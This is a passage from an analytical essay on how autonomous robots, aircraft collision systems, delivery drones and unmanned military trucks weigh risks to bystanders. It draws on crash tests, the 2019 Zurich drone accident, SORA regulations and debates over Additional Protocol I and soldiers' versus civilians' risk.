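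A safety filter is a separate program that checks commands from the main planner and replaces any that are unsafe. The override Malmir and colleagues tested was a crude example. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a more rigorous filter for robot arms. In every control cycle, the filter computes all the positions the person and the robot could occupy and checks whether they could touch.

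Forbidding contact in this way would immobilise a robot in a dense crowd. A person moving at 2 m/s can reach any point within 2 metres in one second, which covers an area of about 12.6 square metres. At one person per square metre, about a dozen people could reach the spot in front of the robot within that second.

The robot-arm filter is more promising for crowds because it permits contact but limits the force. However, its guarantee mainly covers brief impacts, after which the person can move away, and it needs an additional method for sustained pressure. In a packed crowd, a wall or other people may keep a person from moving away after the robot bumps her, so the sustained pressure could be worse than the bump.

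Both methods also depend on the robot knowing where people are. One person can hide another, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out its own position. A calculated collision chance of 0.02 per cent does not include the risk to a child the robot has failed to detect.

### Injuries from slow robots

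Even a robot at walking speed can hurt people. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a mobility robot into two crash-test dummies, one representing a man and the other a child one metre tall. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

At 3.1 m/s, the child had a 14 per cent risk of a serious head injury. The risk of a serious chest injury was about 32 per cent with the lighter robot and 51 per cent with the heavier one. The adult had a 33 per cent risk of a broken shin. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, the tests showed no significant risk of serious head or chest injury to the child, but the adult still had a 7.7 per cent risk of a broken shin at the lower speed and 14.9 per cent at the higher.

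Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that keeping impact speed below 1.5 m/s can reduce the risk of injury to under 5 per cent. This holds for injuries to the child's head and chest, but not for those to the adult's shin. The limit applies to the robot's speed relative to the person, so a child running at 2 m/s into a stationary robot would exceed it. Passive safety therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless collision.

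The fall after the impact may be worse than the impact. In 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy hit the ground hard enough to make a serious head injury likely. The adult dummy did so in one of the three trials in which it fell. Driving slowly did not remove this danger. A dummy cannot put out its hands or regain its balance, so the tests probably exaggerate the risk to a healthy adult, though less so for a frail one.

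Making robots softer can reduce injuries without requiring the robots to stop. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, a rubber surface reduced a standard measure of head injury by up to 93 per cent. If a manufacturer omits a soft cover, it is harder to argue that a later injury was necessary. Yet *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) reports that the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots has no requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders.

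### Humanoid robots that fall

Passive safety assumes a robot can stop and stay at rest. A two-legged robot has to balance all the time, so cutting its power can make it fall on somebody. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 events involving people and humanoid robots into twelve kinds of accident. The most common is the robot falling onto a person, with 18 events (14.3 per cent). These figures don't show how often this happens per hour of use.

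A simple calculation suggests how hard such a blow could be. If a robot of height *L* topples like a rigid pole, its head moves at

v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ))

when it has tilted by an angle θ. The head of a robot 1.3 metres tall would be moving at about 3 m/s when it came down to the height of the one-metre child dummy's head. That is close to the highest speed in the crash tests, although the mass behind the blow would differ.

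Engineers have recently taught humanoids to fall better, mainly to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one program to predict falls and another to control them. The second takes over only when a fall is unavoidable, and moves the robot to limit damage to its sensors, motors and structure. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to minimise damage to the robot, because one broken joint can put it out of service. In *Robot Crash Course* (2025), designers decide before training how much to protect each part of the robot.

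A robot programmed only to minimise damage to itself when it falls may fall on a child standing in front of it if falling forwards would damage it least. Saving the robot cannot justify that risk. The program would have to rule out directions with people in them first, then choose the remaining direction that would do the least damage to the robot.

Salvini and colleagues illustrate a better response, in which a robot that children have pushed off balance tilts so that it falls into free space. This may be impossible if the program takes over only once the fall is unavoidable, when the robot has little control over which way it falls. Padding could help whatever the direction. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid fitted with soft protectors fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. The falls tested the robot's durability, so they do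 not show how much the padding would protect a person underneath.

In a dense crowd, a robot may have no direction in which it can fall without hitting someone. A robot 1.3 metres tall can fall anywhere within a circle of about 5.3 square metres, which would contain about five people at a density of one per square metre. In that case, the operator's decision to send the robot into the crowd matters more than anything the software controlling its fall can do.

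## Aircraft and drones that avoid collisions above people

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so it has to manoeuvre quickly to avoid a collision, which may endanger passengers in a third aircraft or people on the ground. When a crewed aircraft avoids a collision, it also protects the people aboard. A drone with nobody aboard is only property, so its designers can program it to crash rather than endanger people.

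### Pulling a fighter up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over forty years to such crashes. Older F-16s only warned the pilot. The warnings had to come early to leave time to react, so many were needless and pilots learned to ignore them. A pilot who had passed out could not respond.

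The automatic system repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is a roll to wings level, then a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).
2. It scans a digital terrain map ahead of the aircraft. The scanned area is a fan in level flight, bends into a turn, and becomes an octagon in a steep dive.
3. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a profile of the ground.
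4. It lays the predicted path over the profile. If they touch anywhere, the system flies the recovery and then hands control back to the pilot.

Because the system tests the recovery path and not the current one, it can wait until the pilot is out of time. This builds the necessity requirement into the timing, but it also makes the manoeuvre violent. Ignoring the roll, a pull-up uses a height of roughly

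h = v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

where *v* is the speed, γ the dive angle and *n* the strength of the pull-up in g. At 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up uses about 210 metres and a 3 g pull-up about 430. The gentler recovery would have to start 1.7 seconds earlier, when the pilot might still be diving on purpose.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of precedence:

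1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If two requirements conflict, the higher one takes priority. The system therefore becomes inactive when a recovery might cause harm or obstruct the mission. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* gives the example of software that switches itself off when it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up could then drive the aircraft into the ground.

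The second requirement is more surprising because it seems to put a training exercise ahead of the pilot's life. Yet a system that sometimes failed to act might save more lives than one that kept interrupting pilots, since they had already stopped listening to warnings that came too often and they can override Auto GCAS.

The ranking leaves some pilots unprotected. Auto GCAS goes into standby once the landing gear is down, but some F-16s crash because they stray from the correct approach to the runway. Griffin and colleagues report that an automatic recovery during landing would be hard to integrate and could easily trigger when nothing was wrong.

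The calculation doesn't include people on the ground. This rarely matters, because pulling up takes the aircraft away from them. Other aircraft are a bigger concern, since a terrain map doesn't show them. Griffin and colleagues describe a separate system, still in development at the time, to prevent collisions between fighters.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One was a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during training on 5 May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, Air Combat Command reports. These tests are good evidence that the recovery works once it starts, but little evidence of how often the system starts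 one needlessly in service. The Air Force gives no count of nuisance activations alongside its count of saves, so nobody can calculate how many needless 5 g pull-ups pilots endure for each life saved.

### Looking up an escape in a table

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its hand-written rules are designed for pilots who respond in a standard way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed a conflicting instruction from air traffic control.

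ACAS X, a family of systems intended to succeed TCAS, replaces most of those rules with a table that a computer works out in advance. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the method. Each entry covers a state, such as "200 feet below the other aircraft, climbing, 20 seconds from a possible collision". The expected cost of a state *s* is

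J(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ]

where *c* is the immediate cost of an action and *T* the probability that it leads to the next state, s′. A near mid-air collision has a large cost and an alert a small one. Reversing an earlier instruction, or demanding a steeper climb or descent, costs extra. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards, one time step after another, until it has the best action for every state. With as many as ten million states, this takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates the probable states once a second, looks up their costs and advises the action with the lowest average.

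The penalty assigned to an alert determines how high the risk of a near collision must be before the system alerts. In an invented example, a near collision has a penalty of 1, an alert has a penalty of 0.01, and an alert cuts the chance of a near collision by four fifths. The system then alerts only if the chance of a near collision without an alert exceeds 1.25 per cent. If the penalty for an alert is 0.05, the threshold rises to 6.25 per cent.

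When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, ACAS X may delay its alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher, because an early alert might send a pilot the wrong way.

In simulations, ACAS X cut the risk of a near collision by almost half compared with TCAS. It issued 40 per cent fewer alerts, but 38 per cent more on approaches to parallel runways. These are the developers' own results from before the first planned flight test.

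### When a third aircraft is nearby

Climbing to avoid one aircraft can put a plane in the path of another. In *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013) have ACAS X look up a numerical penalty for each action separately for every nearby aircraft, then combine the penalties to find the best action overall.

Suppose one aircraft is above and another below. In this invented example, the costs are simply added.

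| Action | Cost from aircraft above | Cost from aircraft below | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Descend | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Level off | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

When an aircraft is between two others, its system would descend if it considered only the one above and climb if it considered only the one below. Adding the two assessments together favours levelling off. The system may also send instructions to the upper aircraft not to descend and to the lower one not to climb, if both have compatible equipment.

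Asmar and Kochenderfer distinguish unresolved near collisions, which happen with or without the system, from induced ones, which happen only because of it. This is close to the distinction between failing to avert a risk and imposing one. The usual safety measure, the risk ratio, combines the two. If 1,000 near collisions would occur without a system, and the system prevents 960 but induces 8, then 48 remain and the risk ratio is 0.048. A second system that prevented all 1,000 but induced 48 would have the same ratio. It would impose six times as much risk on people who were otherwise safe, so a designer who cares about bystanders needs separate counts of unresolved and induced near collisions.

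The state also leaves out how many people are aboard, so an airliner and a two-seater on identical paths get the same treatment.

### How regulators assess the ground below a drone

Many aviation authorities assess drone operations using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. Version 2.5, set out in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), aims for less than one death on the ground per million flight hours and sets separate targets for mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft. It does not cover financial losses, so the value of the drone cannot offset danger to a pedestrian.

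An operator first marks out the space where the drone will fly, a margin around it for abnormal situations, and a buffer on the ground where the drone should come down if it leaves this space. The drone's size, its speed, and the highest population density within this footprint determine the ground risk class before any safety measures are counted.

| People per km² | Drone up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Drone up to 3 m and 35 m/s |
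|---|---|---|
| Controlled area | 1 | 1 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 |

A controlled area is one from which the operator keeps out everyone not involved in the flight. Measures such as a parachute can lower the ground risk class. If it is still above 7, the operator cannot use SORA and needs the stricter process for certified aircraft. CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* adds that a drone of at most 250 grams, flying no faster than 25 m/s, counts as class 1 wherever it flies. Operators can often lower the class because people are sheltered indoors, but not when they fly over large open-air crowds.

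The method covers many evasive manoeuvres in advance, because the operator has to assess the ground beneath the margin as well as the planned route. However, the density figures can be crude, because the population maps described in the guidelines of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, give each area a single value. A market square therefore has the same density at dawn as during a concert. Layers that vary over time may be added later.

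SORA's target is a cap on average deaths per flight hour. It does not specify whether a drone should accept more danger to people below to spare people in another aircraft.

### A dodge over a suburb and over a square

In a hypothetical example, a drone has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a light aircraft with two people aboard, and a collision would give each of them a 50 per cent chance of dying. Dodging removes that danger, which averts 0.01 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.01 expected deaths, but adds a 1 per cent chance that the drone crashes. The wreck would hit an area of 5 m² and kill 30 per cent of the people in it.

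| | Suburb | Crowded square |
|---|---|---|
| People per m² | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths averted | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths imposed | 0.000015 | 0.0075 |
| Averted ÷ imposed | 667 | 1.3 |

The dodge saves more lives than it takes in both places, so it passes a simple balance. Over the square, it fails a rule that requires three lives saved for each life lost. The two rules give different results when the density is between about 0.22 and 0.67 people per m². SORA's highest band starts at 0.05 people per m² and has no upper limit, so the ground risk class cannot determine whether the dodge passes either rule. The drone would need a recent count of the people below.

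The result also depends on where the wreckage would fall if the drone did not dodge. The example assumes that a collision would drop it somewhere empty, such as a river. If it would land on the same square instead, the drone already has a 1 per cent chance of falling on the crowd, and dodging only replaces that chance with another. The dodge is then clearly right because it adds no risk.

If the other aircraft is also an empty drone, a dodge is justified only if it keeps wreckage from falling on people.

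Based on the same impact figures, an uncontrolled crash causes 0.0015 expected deaths over the suburb and 0.75 over the square. To meet SORA's target, the operator can therefore lose control at most once every 1,500 flight hours over the suburb and once every 750,000 hours over the square.

### Choosing where to come down

A damaged drone that still has some power may be able to choose its landing site. Its software can start with a list of sites the operator surveyed before the flight, discard any that the battery or the wind puts out of reach, and compare the expected deaths at the rest. The comparison has to include deaths along the route, since the drone may fall on the way.

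Suppose a drone is failing over the crowded square, and a controlled landing there would kill 3 per cent of the people it hit. Landing at once would cause 5 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.075 expected deaths. If the drone flew to an empty field instead, a 10 per cent chance of falling on the suburb in between would add only 0.00015. A 10 per cent chance of falling before it left the square would add 0.075, which would remove the advantage of flying on. A drone should therefore leave the crowd before landing if its fault is minor, but land early if it can't stay up for long.

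A camera can check whether the site is empty. Maps alone are a poor guide to this in places people visit only occasionally, such as a wood where a playgroup meets.

### The Zurich crash of May 2019

On 9 May 2019 a delivery drone fell into a wood in Zurich. Matternet, an American company, operated it for Swiss Post to carry blood samples between a university site and a hospital, but it was empty on this return flight. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* reconstructs the flight.

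About 47 seconds after take-off, the drone began to vibrate strongly. The investigators could not establish why, but suggest a bird strike or a damaged propeller. The flight software used only two of the three motion sensors. When the two disagreed, it could not determine which was wrong, although the unused sensor still agreed with one of them. After another 24 seconds, the disagreement passed a fixed limit, and the software stopped all four motors and released the parachute.

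When the drone's parachute opened, the jolt cut its rope against a sharp edge on the frame, and the drone fell from about 100 metres. It hit the ground about 50 metres from children and two kindergarten teachers. Nobody was hurt, but the people there had not heard the warning signal, and the person monitoring the flight had no chance to intervene.

The software ended the flight if the sensors disagreed too much, whatever was below. Such a rule can be sensible, because a drone that can no longer determine its orientation may fly off towards more people. But the harm the rule may cause depends on the parachute. The 11.2 kg drone hit the ground with about 11,000 joules of kinetic energy, ignoring air resistance, whereas a working parachute would have reduced this to about 118 joules.

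Even 118 joules exceeds the 80 joules that regulators have often used as the threshold for a fatal injury. Under a much stricter US rule from 2021, drones that may fly over people without restriction must not cause an injury worse than a rigid object would cause by transferring about 15 joules. For restricted flights over people, the limit is about 34 joules. These limits on harm apply however unlikely a crash is.

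An almost identical Matternet drone had crashed in January 2019 after losing its satellite positioning signal. The investigators found that it had still been flying stably, so a powered landing might have been possible. Its software released the parachute instead, although the necessity requirement calls for the milder option.

### What changed afterwards

The Swiss aviation office told the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board that both it and the manufacturer had overlooked the flaw in the parachute's attachment. Matternet removed the sharp edges, added steel sheathing and fitted a second rope. It also installed a louder, 100-decibel siren, cut the maximum speed from 20 to 16 m/s, and switched the software to two sensors with better protection from vibration. The aviation office let flights resume after a SORA assessment in which an independent body checked the parachute.

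The final report, published in 2023, also recommended that drones attempt a controlled end to the flight before releasing the parachute, and that a parachute landing not risk serious injury. Matternet did not list a slower descent among its changes. To land with less than 80 joules of kinetic energy, the empty drone would have to descend at about 3.8 m/s instead of the estimated 4.6 m/s.

The investigators also recommended a propulsion system with more redundancy. A drone with four rotors comes down if one fails. Assuming that each motor unit fails once in 1,600 hours, they calculated that this would happen once every 400 hours. A drone with six rotors can survive some double failures, and they estimated one total failure in about 85,000 hours. Using the invented impact figures above, and without a parachute, a four-rotor drone would miss SORA's target over both the suburb and the crowded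 square, while a six-rotor drone would meet it only over the suburb.

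## Military vehicles escaping an attack among civilians

A delivery drone with no one aboard can crash to spare the people below, and its owner loses only property. An army has more reason to want a vehicle back, even with no one aboard, because the enemy may capture it and soldiers elsewhere may be waiting for its cargo. A military vehicle may also be carrying soldiers.

Suppose an unmanned supply truck is driving down a market street when gunmen open fire from a roof. A burning van blocks the road behind. About thirty shoppers, who are innocent obstructors, stand between the truck and a side road ahead. The truck can stay where it is, creep forward with its horn sounding, or drive out fast. The table gives invented figures for the total risk to each group, so four soldiers who each face a risk of 0.3 count as 1.20.

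| Action | Four soldiers aboard | Two wounded aboard | Cargo only | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Creeping out | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Driving out fast | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

If everyone's risk counts equally, creeping out has the lowest total risk with soldiers aboard (0.85) and with wounded aboard (0.45). With only cargo aboard, the truck should stay. An army might not count everyone's risk equally, though, and the law of war does not clearly require it to.

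### Whether driving away is an attack

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". An autonomous military truck that returns fire is therefore carrying out an attack, even if the enemy shot first, and so is one that rams a gunman who steps into the road. In both cases the army must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage.

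Driving through the shoppers to get away is harder to classify. It is violent, but the violence is not directed at the adversary, so on a literal reading the proportionality rule doesn't apply. Oddly, under that reading the rule covers injuries to three shoppers if the truck hits them while ramming a gunman beside them, but not if it hits the same three shoppers with no gunman in the way.

Article 51(2) of the protocol supports a wider reading, because it forbids making civilians the object of attack, which would make little sense if only violence against enemy fighters could be an attack. Lawyers who study cyber warfare also tend to define an attack by whether it is likely to injure people or damage things, and driving fast into a crowd would meet that test. The case for a narrower reading is that the truck's purpose is to leave, and that the words "against the adversary" must exclude some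 kinds of violence.

Classifying the truck's escape as an attack would help the shoppers in some ways. Under Article 57(2), the army would have to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, give an effective warning if circumstances permit, and suspend the attack if the harm turned out to be excessive. The truck would need to sound its horn, move out slowly if that was feasible, and remain able to stop halfway. But the army, unlike the owner of an empty robotaxi, could then also weigh the shoppers' injuries against a military advantage, which might include saving the truck and its cargo.

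### The duty of constant care

Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this is wider than the rest of the article, which deals with attacks. Military operations also include troop movements, manoeuvres and retreats. He concludes that Article 57(1) can create obligations by itself. If he is right, the army owes the shoppers care whether or not the escape is an attack.

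Other lawyers treat the paragraph as a preamble that has legal force only through the detailed rules after it. The ICRC's commentary describes those rules as the practical application of the principle, and the article's title refers only to precautions in attack. The commentary also defines military operations as activities carried out "with a view to combat", which fits a supply truck fleeing a gunfight poorly. Quéguiner still has the better argument, because it would be strange if an army's duty of care to civilians applied on the way to a battle but lapsed when it drove away.

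The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the duty still applies to them. According to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, customary law also imposes the duties of precaution on parties to both civil wars and wars between states.

Gunmen who herd shoppers into the road break the law, because Article 51(7) prohibits using the presence or movements of civilians to impede military operations. Even then, under Article 51(8), the army must still meet its own obligations to civilians.

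The duty of constant care includes no ratio that an engineer could program. It is easier to apply to decisions made before the ambush, such as whether to send the truck through a market at noon when a ring road is open. Article 58 supports this by requiring each side, as far as feasible, to avoid locating military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The word "locating" does not quite fit a moving truck, but the reason for the rule still applies.

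Planning also seems to produce better judgments. Quéguiner cites an assessment of the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American forces estimated civilian harm fairly well for planned targets, but much worse for targets that appeared suddenly, which they often bombed disproportionately. He accepts that sudden cases require a faster analysis using criteria set beforehand. Software that responds to ambushes would have to work this way, so the quality of the criteria matters more than how fast the truck applies them.

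Human rights law may fill some of the gap. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Kirchmair used to argue for regulating dilemmas on the road, allows potentially lethal force only where it is absolutely necessary for one of a few purposes. These include defending a person against unlawful violence, but not saving property. For the truck with only cargo aboard, this is much stricter than the law of war. But states disagree about how far their human rights duties apply to soldiers abroad and in active fighting, so the shoppers may not be able to rely on the convention in those situations.

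### Self-defence by a unit and by a state

An army would probably describe the truck's escape as self-defence, which can mean two very different things here.

Unit self-defence is the right of soldiers to protect themselves and their unit from attack. Rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, normally preserve this right. According to US Marine Corps training material cited in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms* (Retter, 2024), an imminent threat need not be immediate, and proportionate force is reasonable in type, length and scope. This standard applies to force against the people who pose the threat. It could justify shooting at the attackers, but it does not justify running over civilians, because they threaten nobody.

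A state's right of self-defence concerns whether it may go to war or use force abroad at all. Proportionality under that right applies to the state's whole response to an armed attack. Whether the state meets this test does not determine whether its soldiers treat civilians lawfully.

Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons from a state's self-defence in advance. She argues that the legality of using them depends mostly on how they were programmed and whether they were activated in the right circumstances. A supply truck isn't a weapon, but the reasoning applies well to it, because the officer who dispatched the truck may have no time to intervene once an ambush starts. Kleczkowska expects the person who activates a weapon to understand its limits and to have a plan for avoiding civilian harm. For the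 truck, this would include knowing what it does when people block its way. She accepts that designers cannot foresee every situation, so even a carefully programmed machine may break the law.

### How much risk soldiers must accept

The argument for driving out slowly depends on counting a soldier's risk the same as a shopper's. If a soldier's risk counts more than about 1.4 times as much as a shopper's, driving out fast scores better. Philosophers have argued for years about whether an army may favour its soldiers in this way, mostly in connection with Israel's wars in Gaza.

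The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin published a doctrine for fighting terrorism in 2005. In 2009 the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer summarised it as claiming that the safety of "our" soldiers takes precedence over that of "their" civilians. South Jerusalem's *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009) quotes Margalit and Walzer calling this claim wrong and dangerous because it erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants.

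Kasher and Yadlin denied holding that view in a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 2009. They wrote that a state is responsible for everyone in territory under its effective control, whatever their citizenship. Outside such territory, they wrote, soldiers must make an effort to reduce harm to civilians, which may be demanding but need not put the soldiers' lives in jeopardy.

Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, argue that soldiers are citizens in uniform, so the state must be able to give them a compelling reason for risking their lives. Defending its people against attack is one. In their view, the state has no such reason to add to soldiers' risk in order to protect the neighbours of terrorists in territory it does not control. They call the risk that a mission requires "justified", and much of the risk that Walzer would add "excessive".

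They also object that Walzer's requirement to accept "some risk" is too vague. In a large operation, each commander would choose a different level of risk for soldiers to accept. An engineer writing the truck's software would also find the requirement too vague.

Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, answers that proportionality sometimes rules out the attack that is safest for soldiers, so anyone who accepts the rule must accept some additional risk to them. He thinks philosophers cannot set the amount from their offices, so officers have to judge whether it falls within an acceptable range. A democratic state can reply to the soldier's question that it is trying to avoid killing innocent people.

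Walzer is persuasive that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians, since a proportionality rule that never required this would hardly limit how they fight. His answer about how much risk they must accept works less well for a driverless truck. No officer is there to judge the acceptable range, so somebody has to choose a weighting or a speed limit beforehand.

Kasher and Yadlin's argument about warnings is also weaker in the market than in the battles they discuss. They stress that civilians can often protect themselves by heeding warnings, and Israel made more than 150,000 warning calls during its 2008–09 operation in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer replied in The New York Review of Books that some people never leave, for example because they are ill, caring for someone who is, or afraid of looters. The shoppers have an even better excuse for being there, because nobody warned them.

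The argument from effective control may even favour the shoppers, because supply trucks often drive through territory their army already holds. Kasher and Yadlin say in their letter that a state with effective control should use police methods, under which no collateral damage is legitimate. The army could answer that it does not control a street where gunmen are shooting at its trucks. Margalit and Walzer object to the whole distinction on similar grounds, arguing that an army that controlled the territory would not need to attack it. Effective control is a poor basis for software, because a single ambush can change whether the army has it.

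### Later replies in the dispute

Margalit and Walzer's claim concerns only risks that an army itself imposes. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* criticises the idea that commanders should weigh foreign civilians as if they were citizens of their own state. In a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, Margalit and Walzer denied that a state owes foreigners everything it owes its citizens, such as health care. They also accept that Israel could risk soldiers to rescue its own hostages, as it did at Entebbe, without having to do the same for other countries' citizens. The truck would itself impose a risk by driving into the shoppers, so the claim covers them.

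Another reply, a letter in The New York Review of Books, argued that professional soldiers accept death or injury as an occupational risk, whereas most Israeli soldiers are conscripts. On this view, a truck carrying conscripts might be allowed to drive more aggressively than one carrying volunteers. Kasher and Yadlin doubt that volunteering settles the matter, because consent does not entitle a state to take any risk it likes with someone's life. Conscription gives the state more responsibility for its soldiers, but it is hard to see why the shoppers should bear more risk as a result.

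In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, Jeff McMahan argues that giving soldiers priority could be plausible only for those fighting a just war, because soldiers with unjust aims cannot be entitled to kill additional civilians to make their own task safer. But nearly every army believes its cause is just and would therefore switch on a setting reserved for just wars.

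The National Interest's *Just and Unjust Wars in Palestine* takes the strictest position, that neither law nor common morality lets armies kill innocent civilians to protect their own soldiers. This overstates the law, because the protocol prohibits only excessive incidental harm. If adopted as a moral rule, it would forbid the truck from driving out fast and perhaps even slowly.

Outsiders can struggle to find out what soldiers are told. *The Most Moral Army in the World*, a critical article about the Israeli military's ethical code, says that the revised code did not seem to have been published in full, and that its principles for fighting terrorism appeared in academic articles instead. Software would at least leave a record, because investigators with access to the code could see, for example, that an army had given its soldiers' risk a weight of two.

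### Soldiers' safety as a military advantage

Kasher and Yadlin also argue that, legally, the military advantage of an operation includes the reduction in risk to soldiers. The protocol refers only to a "concrete and direct" advantage and does not settle whether soldiers' safety counts. There is a good case for including it, because an army that loses its soldiers cannot fight. But if it counts without limit, an army can shift almost any danger from its soldiers to civilians and treat that as a military advantage.

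The weight given to the soldiers' safety matters more in an ambush than in most attacks, because protecting them is nearly the whole purpose of the escape. If their safety did not count, there would be little justification for moving the truck. If it counts fully, a commander could argue that the risk from driving out fast is not excessive, because it averts a risk of 1.00 to the soldiers and imposes a risk of 0.90 on the shoppers.

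The duty to take feasible precautions then matters more than the proportionality rule. Creeping out would reduce the shoppers' risk from 0.90 to 0.05 but add 0.60 to the soldiers' risk. Deciding whether a precaution is still "feasible" when it adds that much risk means deciding how much risk soldiers must accept, which is the question the philosophers dispute.

None of these arguments gives an empty truck any priority. Kasher and Yadlin base theirs on the duty a state owes to a citizen it sends into danger, and a state has no such duty to a truck.

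### Whether a machine can hold back longer

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots could behave better than soldiers in some respects because they have no life to lose. According to Retter, Arkin holds that a robot need not shoot first when it is unsure of someone's intentions. It can demand strong evidence of hostility, or test an approaching person's intentions before it responds. Arkin also argues that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people ignore information that contradicts what they already believe.

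*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, similarly argues that robots would not feel the stress and anger that lead some soldiers to commit war crimes. It follows Arkin in aiming for machines that do better than human soldiers, not perfect ones.

The argument applies even better to an ambushed supply truck than to an armed robot. A frightened driver may accelerate into a crowd because staying could kill him, but a truck with no one aboard can stay still under fire, and the army loses only equipment.

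However, machines show this restraint only if they are designed to. Suppose the army adds a penalty *L* for losing the truck, and the chance of losing it is 1 if it stays, 0.6 if it creeps out and 0.1 if it drives out fast. The software then compares *L*, 0.6*L* + 0.05 and 0.1*L* + 0.90. It stays only if *L* is below 0.125, and it drives into the crowd at speed if *L* is above 1.7. Engineers could arrive at such a high value by adjusting the software until it stopped losing trucks, even if the army never openly said that a truck is worth almost two lives.

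The argument also fails when people are aboard, because their lives are at risk. A designer who relies on an empty truck being able to wait must make sure the truck can detect whether anyone is inside.

Standing still can also harm shoppers, because a military truck draws fire. If another minute of shooting would expose them to a risk of 0.10, and driving out slowly would expose them to a risk of 0.05, leaving is safer for both the shoppers and the cargo. The gunmen would be responsible for most of the harm, but the truck could still prevent it. Moving just far enough to draw the fire away from the stalls might protect the shoppers even better.

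Finally, gunmen can learn that unoccupied trucks wait for people in the road, as people in San Francisco learned that robotaxis stop for them. They could then halt a supply line by sending children into the road. That military disadvantage gives the army a reason to escort its trucks or choose emptier roads, but it does not make the children liable to harm.

### What the cargo is worth

Losing a truck with no one aboard can still endanger people elsewhere. Suppose the truck carries ammunition for twenty soldiers under siege, and losing the load would add 0.01 to each soldier's risk. Saving it would then avert a total risk of 0.20. If creeping out were certain to save the load, it would avert four times as much risk as it imposed. Driving out fast would impose a risk of 0.90 to avert 0.20, so it fails even a simple comparison of the two.

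The averted risk also depends on what happens if the load is lost. If another truck could deliver the same ammunition an hour later without much danger, saving the first truck averts almost no risk. An army should therefore value a vehicle by the difference its loss would make before a replacement arrives. The label "essential to the mission" is too broad for this, because a commander could apply it to most of what an army carries.

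The Rome Statute's defence for protecting essential military property applies only against unlawful force. In a war between states, uniformed soldiers who ambush an enemy supply truck may be acting lawfully, provided they respect the civilians around it. In that case, the truck's owner could not use the defence.

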